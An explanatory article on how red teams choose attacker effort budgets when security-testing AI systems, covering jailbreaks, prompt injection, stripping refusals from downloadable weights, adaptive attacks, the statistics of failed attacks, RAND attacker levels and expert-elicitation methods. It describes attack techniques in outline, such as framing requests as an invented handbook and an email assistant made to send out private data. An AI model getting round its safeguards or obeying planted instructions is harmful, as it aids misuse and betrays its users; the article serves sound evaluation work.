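# Expert judgement in choosing attacker effort levels for security testing of AI systems

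## What a security test assumes about the attacker

A security test of an AI system is an authorised attempt to make the system do something its developer or users do not want. AI companies run such tests before they release a chatbot or an agent (a system that acts through tools such as email or a web browser), and government institutes and independent laboratories run their own. The people or programs that carry out the attacks are called a red team. No red team can try every attack, so somebody has to decide what kind of attacker it should imitate and how much effort that attacker could make. *Attacker effort* means everything that goes into an attack: money, time, skill, queries to the system, computation and access. The *budget* is the limit a test sets on that effort. Experts choose the budget because data rarely determine what it should be. Their choice can change the result, since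 a system that withstands attacks on a small budget may fail under a larger one.

### Three kinds of attack

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. These measures are safeguards, which stop people from misusing or manipulating a system. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden help anyway, for instance by presenting the request as a gap to fill in an invented technical handbook. Someone with a long project needs many answers and may gain little from a single lapse, so testers look hardest for universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. Researchers set their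 own threshold for "most" in each study. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains, which included chemical weapons and hacking.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in material that the system will read. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. An outsider sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant sends private data back.

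Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. An attacker can then retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing, basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals, and the attacker can disable any separate monitoring model. The developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI assessed this approach for downloadable protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but it may not withstand further training.

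An attacker who holds the weights has white-box access and can inspect the model's internal computations. Most users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, meaning they see only its outputs.

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, which can be a share of attempts or a share of requests. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and succeeds 50 times, each time on a different request. The rate is 5% of attempts and 50% of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are between rates that measure different things. The rate depends on the test as well as the system, including the requests, the number of tries, who or what judges success, and the conditions under which the attackers worked.

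### What a failed attack shows

One working jailbreak proves that an AI system has a weakness, but a hundred failed ones do not prove that it has none. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued more generally that no observation can establish that a computer system is secure, because a successful attack may still come. A testable claim has to be narrower, such as "Nobody using these methods for forty hours will get through". One success within the forty hours would refute it.

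How strong a defence looks depends heavily on the attack methods used to test it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences, most of which had looked nearly unbeatable in their inventors' own tests. Those tests had used weak optimisation methods or static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance. The paper instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence or the target's behaviour. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a standard benchmark, but an automated adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The gap between static and adaptive results is often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several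 defences. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

Two tests of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 reached different results. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the GPT-5.6 Sol version. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's documentation. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release and FAR.AI used only static attacks.

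Failed attacks carry some information, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate how much. The amount depends on how much more often the attack succeeds against weak systems than against sound ones. If a red-team campaign that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds, a failure doesn't change the odds. Testers can estimate the success rate against weak systems by running the campaign on a system they know to be weak, which Kaur calls a positive control. Laboratories often have such a system, but almost none report the result. The rate for sound systems is harder to estimate because testers would first need a system they know to be sound.

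### Five choices in one test

In a hypothetical example, a company offers a chatbot to chemistry students. A filter reads each answer before the student sees it and blocks any that would help someone make a toxic gas. The company wants to know whether the filter is good enough for release, and its testers have to use their judgement to choose an attacker, a budget, a set of attacks, a stopping point and a pass mark.

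The testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they can spend. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The testers settle on a chemistry graduate who acts alone, through ordinary paid accounts. They can check some of this, such as what an account holder can see and how many suspicious messages lead the company to suspend the account. They have to judge whether the graduate is the right person to worry about, and the rest of the test depends on that judgement. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears confidence tricksters. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to open the vault and leave the bank falsely reassured. UK AISI's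 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore advises developers to write down the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they are making.

The testers give the graduate forty hours and $500. Prices are easy to look up, but there is no easy way to look up how long a determined person keeps trying before giving up, and published tests differ widely in what they allow. Nasr and colleagues assumed large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors offers no deep security. Timm and colleagues wanted a minimum standard, so they kept to widely accessible methods that need few resources and left out adaptive search, which would have needed too many to run across their whole set of requests. Both budgets suit their purpose, but neither is an estimate of what a particular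 criminal would spend. Herley's argument also implies that a real break-in will expose the mistake if experts wrongly assume an attacker cannot do something, but no observation will ever show that they wrongly assumed an attacker can.

A forty-hour limit doesn't specify how testers spend the time. They could copy prompts from internet forums or study which answers the filter blocks. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and then 500 combinations picked by one experienced red-teamer. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red-teamer's produced 385 and 231. Neither method found any on Anthropic's Claude models. However, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, reports successful attacks on some individual requests to two of those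 models. These were mostly adaptive attacks, and static disguises almost never worked. The two studies count different things, since an isolated success is much weaker than a universal jailbreak. Even so, a team that had tried only static disguises would have found almost nothing. Testers can measure how well each technique worked afterwards, but beforehand they rely on experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the red team's make-up and instructions among the factors that can significantly change the outcome.

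The team might stop at the first success, when the forty hours run out, or after a set number of attempts. Suppose it makes 520 attempts and none gets past the filter. By Kaur's calculation, if the attempts are independent, the true success rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. A filter that let through one in every thousand attempts on average would still block all 520 of them 59% of the time. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, warns that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that the target resisted. If the connection dropped on 60 of the attempts, the team has only 460 results, and the upper bound rises to about 0.65%.

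That calculation requires independent trials, so if the testers learn from each failure, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contained. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter on the model's outputs leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, they would put the leak rate below about one in 5,000, but counted as a much smaller number of campaigns, they support a far weaker bound. The filter also had an easier job than the one in the example, since a few planted secrets are simpler to recognise than every possible description of a toxic gas.

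To set a pass mark, testers must decide what counts as a dangerous answer and how many dangerous answers they will tolerate. Timm and colleagues had a language model score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and chose a threshold for each score. They then measured the error rates of the resulting verdicts against human labels on 600 responses. The automated scoring wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These error rates suggest that when an automated judge finds no successful jailbreaks, it may have missed some.

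For the second decision, Kaur offers a rule based on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the company considers releasing a leaky filter a hundred times worse than needlessly delaying a sound one, and initially thinks the filter is equally likely to be either. The clean results must then shift the odds towards "sound" by a factor of a hundred. If "leaky" means that 1% of attempts get through and "sound" means half that, the company needs 915 clean attempts. If "leaky" means 0.1%, and "sound" is again half that, it needs 9,204. Kaur presents the limit of what a test can support as something to calculate rather than merely judge, and the arithmetic is exact once the inputs are chosen. But someone still has to choose how much worse one mistake is than the other, the starting odds and the leak rate worth worrying about, and in this example a leak rate ten times lower requires a test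 about ten times as large.

### The tester's effort and the attacker's

Suppose instead that the red team gets through the filter after six hours. The log shows how long the testers worked, but not how long the graduate would need or whether the graduate would make the effort.

People often treat these questions as one because the tester's hours are the only hours anyone has measured. UK AISI timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness for the first model, and more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. This is good evidence that the second model's safeguards were harder to beat for people with the institute's skills. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice may not have to develop one. *Security Stress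 Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the downloadable model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that people with little skill can reuse a fixed attack text across many requests once somebody has shared it. Seven hours could therefore be too low an estimate for the first attacker and much too high for later attackers who reuse the same text.

Dollar figures have the same limitation. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume a random search using a toolkit of 67 techniques that FAR.AI had already collected and adapted. Someone starting from nothing would have to assemble a toolkit first, while an experienced attacker would waste less on combinations that rarely work.

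How much effort a real attacker would be willing to make depends on motive, patience and the alternatives. Timm and colleagues note that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, in which case the strongest model's seven hours may not matter. More red-teaming cannot show how much effort real attackers would make. UK AISI has instead proposed feeding red-team results into a separate "uplift model", which estimates how far the barriers would dissuade people from misuse. (Uplift is the added risk or ability that access to an AI system gives a malicious user.) That estimate draws on the tester's effort, tests of what the AI system can do and assumptions about who would attack it.

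## Choosing which attacker to test against

The company with the chemistry chatbot chose to test against a graduate working alone with forty hours and $500. It could have chosen a team of professional hackers or a teenager who copies prompts from forums, and a filter that stops the teenager might not stop the team. Researchers disagree about how to choose. Some put almost no limit on the attacker's resources, while others allow only what a realistic opponent would use. FAR.AI tests models against a minimum standard that it thinks every model should meet, rather than against a realistic opponent.

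### Should the attacker have a limit?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, an assumption they took from cryptography. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 work is the usual source for the rule that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. If the attacker also has ample computing power, the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's limits. They also cite research on image classifiers, in which variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences.

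Even this position includes a limit on the attacker. Cryptographers define security against every attacker who satisfies some computational assumption, for instance that the attack's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Nasr and colleagues would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than current technology can supply. So the dispute is about where to set the limit and what justifies it.

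Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, would set the attacker's effort level much lower. They start from another tradition in computer security, which measures a system's "work factor", the computation an attacker needs to break it, and asks whether a realistic opponent would have that much. Real attackers have finite budgets and choose the attack with the best return. A defender should therefore try to make every successful attack take enough computation to deter them, and need not aim for perfect robustness. Suppose two models receive a request for a defamatory article, and one complies at once while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% broken, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

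Another argument for limiting the attacker's strength is that too strong an attacker produces false alarms. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A national weapons laboratory could probably get past the chemistry company's filter, but it employs chemists and doesn't need help from a student chatbot. If the company delayed its product because of that result, it still wouldn't know whether the graduate could get past the filter. A test that every filter fails also wouldn't help the company choose between two filters.

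Ehghaghi and colleagues also claim that the core problem behind the failures Nasr's team exposed is incomplete cost accounting, because earlier tests treated all queries as equally expensive. This seems only partly right. Testers can record the cost only of attacks that somebody has thought to run. If the developers of the twelve broken defences had logged the computation behind every static attack, they would still have missed the adaptive attacks that succeeded. The cheapest successful attack in a test sets an upper limit on what a break costs, and a better method can suddenly lower the true cost. Nasr's team showed that successful attacks exist, but not that anyone would pay for them. A company that wants to claim its system is too expensive to attack needs to search for the best attack with few limits, then estimate what that attack would cost a realistic opponent.

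Testers who limit an attacker's effort also have to decide what to limit. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences, gives all the techniques within a group the same number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may attract attention. It also limits the attacker to a single user message. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations. On a seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, an attack that uses the model's internal gradients needed about 400 trillion operations per request, on average, to reach a 50% success rate, while filling in ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. A limit of 100 trillion would be ample for the template method but far too low for the gradient attack, even if both had the same number of rounds. Which limit is realistic depends on the attacker's access. Someone with a commercial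 account has to worry about query charges and suspension, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights is mainly limited by computation, because no one is monitoring their queries.

### A minimum that avoids the question

In FAR.AI's comparison of commercial models, Timm and colleagues avoid much of this argument. They think the right level of robustness is hard to determine, because attackers vary and look for the weakest link, but that a minimum is much easier to set. Under their Minimal Standard, a model should withstand readily accessible jailbreaks by using defences that other developers have already described publicly and put into production, so the minimum depends on current industry practice.

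A model that fails has a weakness its developer could have prevented with known engineering, but passing does not guarantee security, as Timm and colleagues say. The standard is therefore useful to people who disagree about attackers, because they can conclude that a company left an obvious weakness unfixed without first agreeing on how patient a criminal would be.

Deciding which techniques count as "readily accessible" still takes some judgement. FAR.AI drew most of its techniques from published papers, code repositories and online communities, but it usually adapted them, and it developed a few itself. A person who pasted a forum post unchanged would probably do worse. A failed test therefore shows that someone with a little skill in adapting attacks could get through, which is a slightly weaker finding than that anyone could. A company that passes still has to decide which stronger attackers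 it needs to withstand.

### The novice and the five levels

Testers who want a realistic opponent need a concrete profile. Clymer and colleagues give one in their worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their hypothetical developer worries about a "novice", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

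*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, covers a much wider range of attackers. It defines five levels of "operational capacity" for people trying to steal a model's weights from the company that made it. Unlike a jailbreak, this requires breaking into a company, and the thief may use bribery or physical entry as well as hacking. Other researchers have still used the levels as general attacker profiles. The table lists them alongside the novice. RAND's spending figures are upper limits for one operation.

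| Profile | People and skill | Time | Money | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, from Clymer and colleagues | One person with little or no relevant experience | More than two weeks | Under $30,000 | Internet, other AI models, black markets |
| RAND level 1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None already in place |
| Level 2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
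| Level 3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but more access |
| Level 4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

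The novice doesn't fit on RAND's scale, because their money puts them between levels 2 and 3 but their skill puts them below level 1. RAND combined funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single ranking in which each level includes everything below it, and it acknowledges that this is a simplification. The ranking works tolerably well for organisations, which tend to have more of everything as they grow, but less well for jailbreaks, where a talented person with no money may get further than a rich amateur.

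The dollar figures are also easy to misread, because they cover spending on one specific operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way to take over the Chrome browser remotely costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it for much less. Two attackers with the same $10 million may therefore have very different capabilities, so the last column of the table matters as much as the money.

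RAND has not revised the budgets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the theft of research ideas and kept the 2024 definitions. Twenty experts consulted for the paper judged several methods feasible even for level 1 attackers, including the use of exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems. These methods succeed mainly because of the victim's mistakes, so the attacker's budget is a poor guide to whether an attack on a careless company will work.

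### Which numbers rest on data

Clymer and colleagues include $30,000 in their definition of a novice but give no evidence for the figure. That is reasonable in a worked example, but a developer who used the number in a real safety case would need to defend it. The two-week threshold rests on the assumption that novices cannot cause large-scale harm any faster. If someone with a good jailbreak needed only ten days, the method would not count that person as having made an attempt. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false and says that developers can make all of them conservative, which here would mean lowering the threshold.

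RAND's budgets are expert judgement too. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security staff, industry specialists and employees of leading AI companies, and developed the levels in consultation with experts. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. All five budgets are powers of ten, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. An operation that costs $1.1 million exceeds the limit for level 3, but it is not importantly different from one that costs $900,000.

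There is better evidence about what attackers can do. For most of its 38 methods of attack, RAND found real cases in which someone had used the method or a close equivalent. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for attackers at each level, and the researchers threw out any score that known cases contradicted, such as one that rated a method impossible for a group that had already used it. The final scores are still only roughly the middle of the experts' opinions, and they describe the most capable actor within each level. Experts agreed more closely about levels 1 to 3 than about the two highest.

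Data on the highest attacker levels are also biased, and collecting more may not fix this. Investigators can count only the operations they detect, and RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups go unnoticed for years. A purely statistical estimate would therefore understate how common and capable these attackers are. Public spending figures provide only a loose check. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10–20% of its military budget. If those figures are annual, a single level 5 operation at the full $1 billion would cost more than the whole programme does in a year. A few states could conceivably fund such an operation, but the comparison doesn't show that any state has spent that much on one target.

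For less skilled attackers, researchers can run experiments. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for UK AISI, designed to measure how access to AI affects what lower-skilled attackers can do. In the trial, 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers can use a trial like this to measure a novice's ability rather than guess it, but not to find out how many such people want to cause harm or how long they would persist without an experimenter's encouragement.

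Repetition can make a judgement look better established than it is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used RAND's levels to describe the attackers in nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by a state. Because RAND had classified operations rather than people, they sensibly defined a level 3 actor as one whose operations reach level 3 at most. The 2025 scenarios and the 2026 RAND report both took the levels from the 2024 study, so their agreement with it adds no independent support for the budgets.

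### The trouble with a typical attacker

A deployed system faces everyone who decides to attack it, but a tester working from a profile of one person may ask only whether a typical attacker would succeed. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that one operation succeeds, and RAND cautions that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations are likely.

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds can be much higher than the average attacker's chance. Suppose 1,000 people independently try to get past a chemistry company's filter. Ten are skilled and each have a one-in-five chance of success, while the other 990 each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The average attacker succeeds about 0.2% of the time, but the chance that somebody gets through is about 90%. With only the ten skilled people, it would be 89%, compared with 9% for the 990 unskilled people. A tester who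 modelled the average attacker, or the most common one, would miss nearly all the risk of a break.

One way to avoid this is to replace the single profile with a spread of attackers. Clymer and colleagues use a distribution of how long different novices would persist. Murray and colleagues do something similar for a whole scenario, estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. The result then depends heavily on the number of attackers, which is hard to estimate. When nine security experts judged how AI would change each of these quantities in one scenario, their answers varied much more for the number of attackers and attempts than for the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while a count has no upper limit.

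A good objection to concentrating on the most skilled attackers is that they often need the system least. Someone who could make a toxic gas unaided gains little from a chatbot. For this reason, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues deals only with novices, after experts have judged from tests of the model's abilities that it could add serious risk only by helping them. But someone can be skilled at breaking safeguards without being skilled at chemistry. Clymer and colleagues observe that many people who look for jailbreaks don't want to misuse the model, yet may find one and share it with those who do.

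### The first finder and the later user

The 2017 Schneier on Security essay *Class Breaks* compares mechanical locks with the electronic ones in hotels. Picking mechanical locks takes a burglar skill and time at every door, but someone who finds a design flaw in an electronic lock can write software that opens every door of that type, then pass it to people with no skill. Similarly, a universal jailbreak can take weeks of effort to find but almost none for later users to apply.

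Sharing also undermines the calculation about the 1,000 attackers, which treated their attempts as independent. If one of the ten skilled people posts a working jailbreak, the other 990 have it too. Schneier on Security compares this to the difference between burglaries, which strike houses one at a time, and floods, which strike the whole town or nobody. Clymer and colleagues assume independent attempts in their basic model, but they also simulate a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone.

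The later user may still have to do a little work. Developers patch attacks that circulate widely, and Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks partly because they expected exact copies to work less well. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its defences every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Against defences like these, a copied attack may work with almost no effort for a day and then stop working. It keeps working against downloaded weights, which the developer can't patch. An attack can also become much less effective when moved to a different model. Attack texts that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on one model succeeded on only 15% of requests when used on another, Qwen3-8B.

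Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ on whether the attack must be easy to apply. FAR.AI's definition depends on how many requests the attack works for. Clymer and colleagues also require that a program can apply the attack automatically, or that a person can do so with trivial effort. An attack that works on nearly every request but needs an expert to rewrite it each time would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Clymer and colleagues' requirement. It would still be a real weakness, but it would be much less useful to a novice.

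Some analysts leave out the finder. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, because they have already bypassed the safeguards or modified a downloadable model. In effect, they assume that getting past the safeguards takes no effort. This is plausible for a criminal group with a good downloadable model, but too pessimistic for a commercial model that nobody has broken. Developers also can't use this assumption to judge whether stronger safeguards would help.

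Much of the disagreement about limits goes away once the finder and the user have separate profiles. The finder could be any talented person with time to spare, even someone who means no harm, so a generous budget like that of Nasr's team makes sense. A realistic budget suits the user, as long as it includes any jailbreaks that person could find or buy. Clymer and colleagues allow for both. Their red team combines skilled contractors with entrants to a public competition, and after release it may search for months, browse forums and buy jailbreaks with the resources a novice would have. They ask that its members be more competent, on average, than individual novices. That standard is low for a finder, because the first person to break the system is unlikely to be average.

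In the chemistry example, the first person to find a way past the filter could be a hobbyist who has no interest in gas but works on the filter every evening for a winter. A forty-hour test would be far too short to imitate that effort.

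## How experts estimate an attacker's budget

If the hobbyist spends two hours on the filter on each of ninety winter evenings, the total is 180 hours, more than four times what the company's testers allowed. Nobody has measured the hours per evening or the number of evenings, so an expert has to estimate both. The estimate can come from one tester's guess, a discussion, or a panel in which an analyst first scores each member on questions with known answers. With all of these methods, experts mostly estimate how much effort a successful attack needs, because they know something about that from their own work. They have much less experience of what a criminal would be willing to spend.

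### From one guess to several rounds

Often the lead tester just picks a number, such as forty hours, because that is a working week and perhaps about how long the last job took. Guessing takes no work and the guess may be good, but nobody else can check it. Even software developers, who estimate effort all the time, often can't explain how they got from understanding a task to a number of hours.

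Experience also helps less than expected. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared how well different people rated the severity of software flaws. Competence in security, from education or work, improved the ratings, but experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students who had specialised in the subject. The paper cites research in other fields where experts did little better than novices on new kinds of problem, because their ready-made rules no longer applied. This evidence is indirect, since rating severity isn't the same as estimating effort, but nobody has ready-made rules for a new safeguard on a new model either.

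Group discussion brings in facts that any one person may lack. One colleague may know how quickly the company suspends suspicious accounts, and another may have watched people trade jailbreaks on forums. But people also adjust their estimates to match each other's for bad reasons. If the most senior person says "forty hours" first, the others may settle near forty without having learned anything, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the estimate is right.

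The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts exchange facts without social pressure. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates the answers without names, the experts revise theirs, and the process repeats until the answers settle or for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose four experts estimate that the chemistry graduate would need 10, 30, 40 and 400 hours. The fourth explains that the company suspends an account after a few suspicious messages, so the graduate would have to keep opening new ones. If the others had forgotten this, they have a good reason to raise their estimates. But if they raise them only because somebody said 400, the estimates move closer together without the panel having learned anything. Readers can tell which happened if the facilitator publishes the first-round answers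 and the reasons for each change.

### Ten experts and thirteen attacks

Google DeepMind used a simplified exchange of this kind to estimate what real cyberattacks cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for the expensive parts of an attack, because help from AI would matter most there. They chose thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage software, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and divided each into phases. They then recruited ten offensive security experts from Google.

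Each expert received detailed descriptions of two attacks. For each phase, they estimated how many days a security specialist of median skill at Google would need to repeat the attackers' work without AI tools, and what the attackers would have to buy. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, since the original attackers may have wasted effort.

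Two experts covered each of seven attacks, and one expert covered each of the other six. The experts in each pair read each other's estimates and reasoning and could revise their own. For attacks with only one expert, a second gave anonymous feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the estimated days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

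| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or destruction) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
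| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The dollar averages depend heavily on SolarWinds and on the assumed salary. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of "actions on objectives" falls from $525,000 to $16,500, while its share of resources only falls from 17.6% to 11%. An attacker who values a year of work at $50,000 would have a tenth of the labour cost, but the shares would change much less, because the same rate applies in every phase. The survey is therefore a better guide to how attackers divide their effort between phases than to how much effort a test should allow.

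Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how far the experts disagreed. They collected ranges and confidence ratings, and had two opinions on seven of the attacks, but published only the averages for each phase. A reader can't tell whether $206,700 for weaponization reflects close agreement or an average of estimates as far apart as $20,000 and $400,000. The dollar figures are also based on what the paper calls the initial estimates of days, so it is unclear whether the exchange between experts changed anything.

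### Weighting experts by their record

A plain average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, instead weights experts by their performance. It is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, meaning a set procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' numerical estimates.

Along with the questions of interest, the analyst asks the experts some calibration questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each one, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the true answer has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the bins, from lowest to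 highest.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. With $N$ questions, let $s_i$ be the share of true answers that landed in bin $i$ and $p_i$ the share that should have. Then

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2ND\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the pattern by at least this much through bad luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

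Calibration alone would reward people for being vague. Someone who always answers "between one minute and ten years" will rarely be wrong. The model therefore adds an information score $K$, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the plausible range. The weight is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off $\alpha$ for poor calibration:

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times K & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

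The analyst scales the weights to add up to one, then uses them to average the experts' probability distributions.

In a made-up example, three experts answer ten calibration questions about past red-team exercises. They then estimate how many hours a particular team will need to get past the chemistry company's filter. Each estimate implies a probability that the team will succeed within forty hours. The cut-off is 0.05.

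| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of success within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 57% | 30% |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 43% | 60% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% | 95% |

Carla was the most precise expert but the least reliable. Six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, when only about one should have. A plain average of the three probabilities is 62%, while Cooke's weights give 43%. Even without the cut-off, Carla would have had almost no influence, because the calibration and information scores are multiplied, which makes it very hard to compensate for bad calibration with confidence. Asha's calibration score is more than 400 times Carla's, while Carla's information score is less than four times Asha's.

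Ten questions is a small sample, though. The scoring rule gives even a perfectly calibrated expert roughly a one-in-twenty chance of scoring below 0.05 and losing all influence. The larger problem is finding questions that resemble the one about the attacker's budget. AI laboratories have suitable material in their unpublished red-team logs, such as how many hours a team needed to find its first universal jailbreak on an older model. UK AISI's two results, ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for the next, would have made good calibration questions before the institute published them. But such questions test how well an expert predicts professional testers, and an expert who does that well may be no better than anyone else at predicting a chemistry graduate working alone.

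### How long it takes to find a software flaw

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, used Cooke's model to combine experts' estimates of how long a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with permission) would need to find a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw for which no fix exists yet). They defined sixteen types of project, one for each combination of four security measures. The combined estimates implied that two weeks would give at least a 50% chance of finding a severe flaw in any type of project. For some types, one ordinary working week was enough for a 95% chance. Each measure increased the estimated effort, but none made a striking difference.

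A year later, the same team found a clearer contrast for business web applications. *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013) combined 21 experts' estimates of how long a professional would need to find a place where the application fails to check what users type in. The four measures this time were security training for the developers, programming interfaces that prevent certain mistakes, tools that test the running application, and tools that analyse its source code. The estimated time for a 95% chance of success rose from seven hours with none of these measures to 53 hours with all four.

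These estimates show why a budget makes little sense without a description of the target. A forty-hour test would be more than five times as long as needed for the unprotected application, so finding nothing would be strong evidence of something unusual. For the well-protected application, forty hours would fall short of the 53 that the experts thought necessary for 95% confidence.

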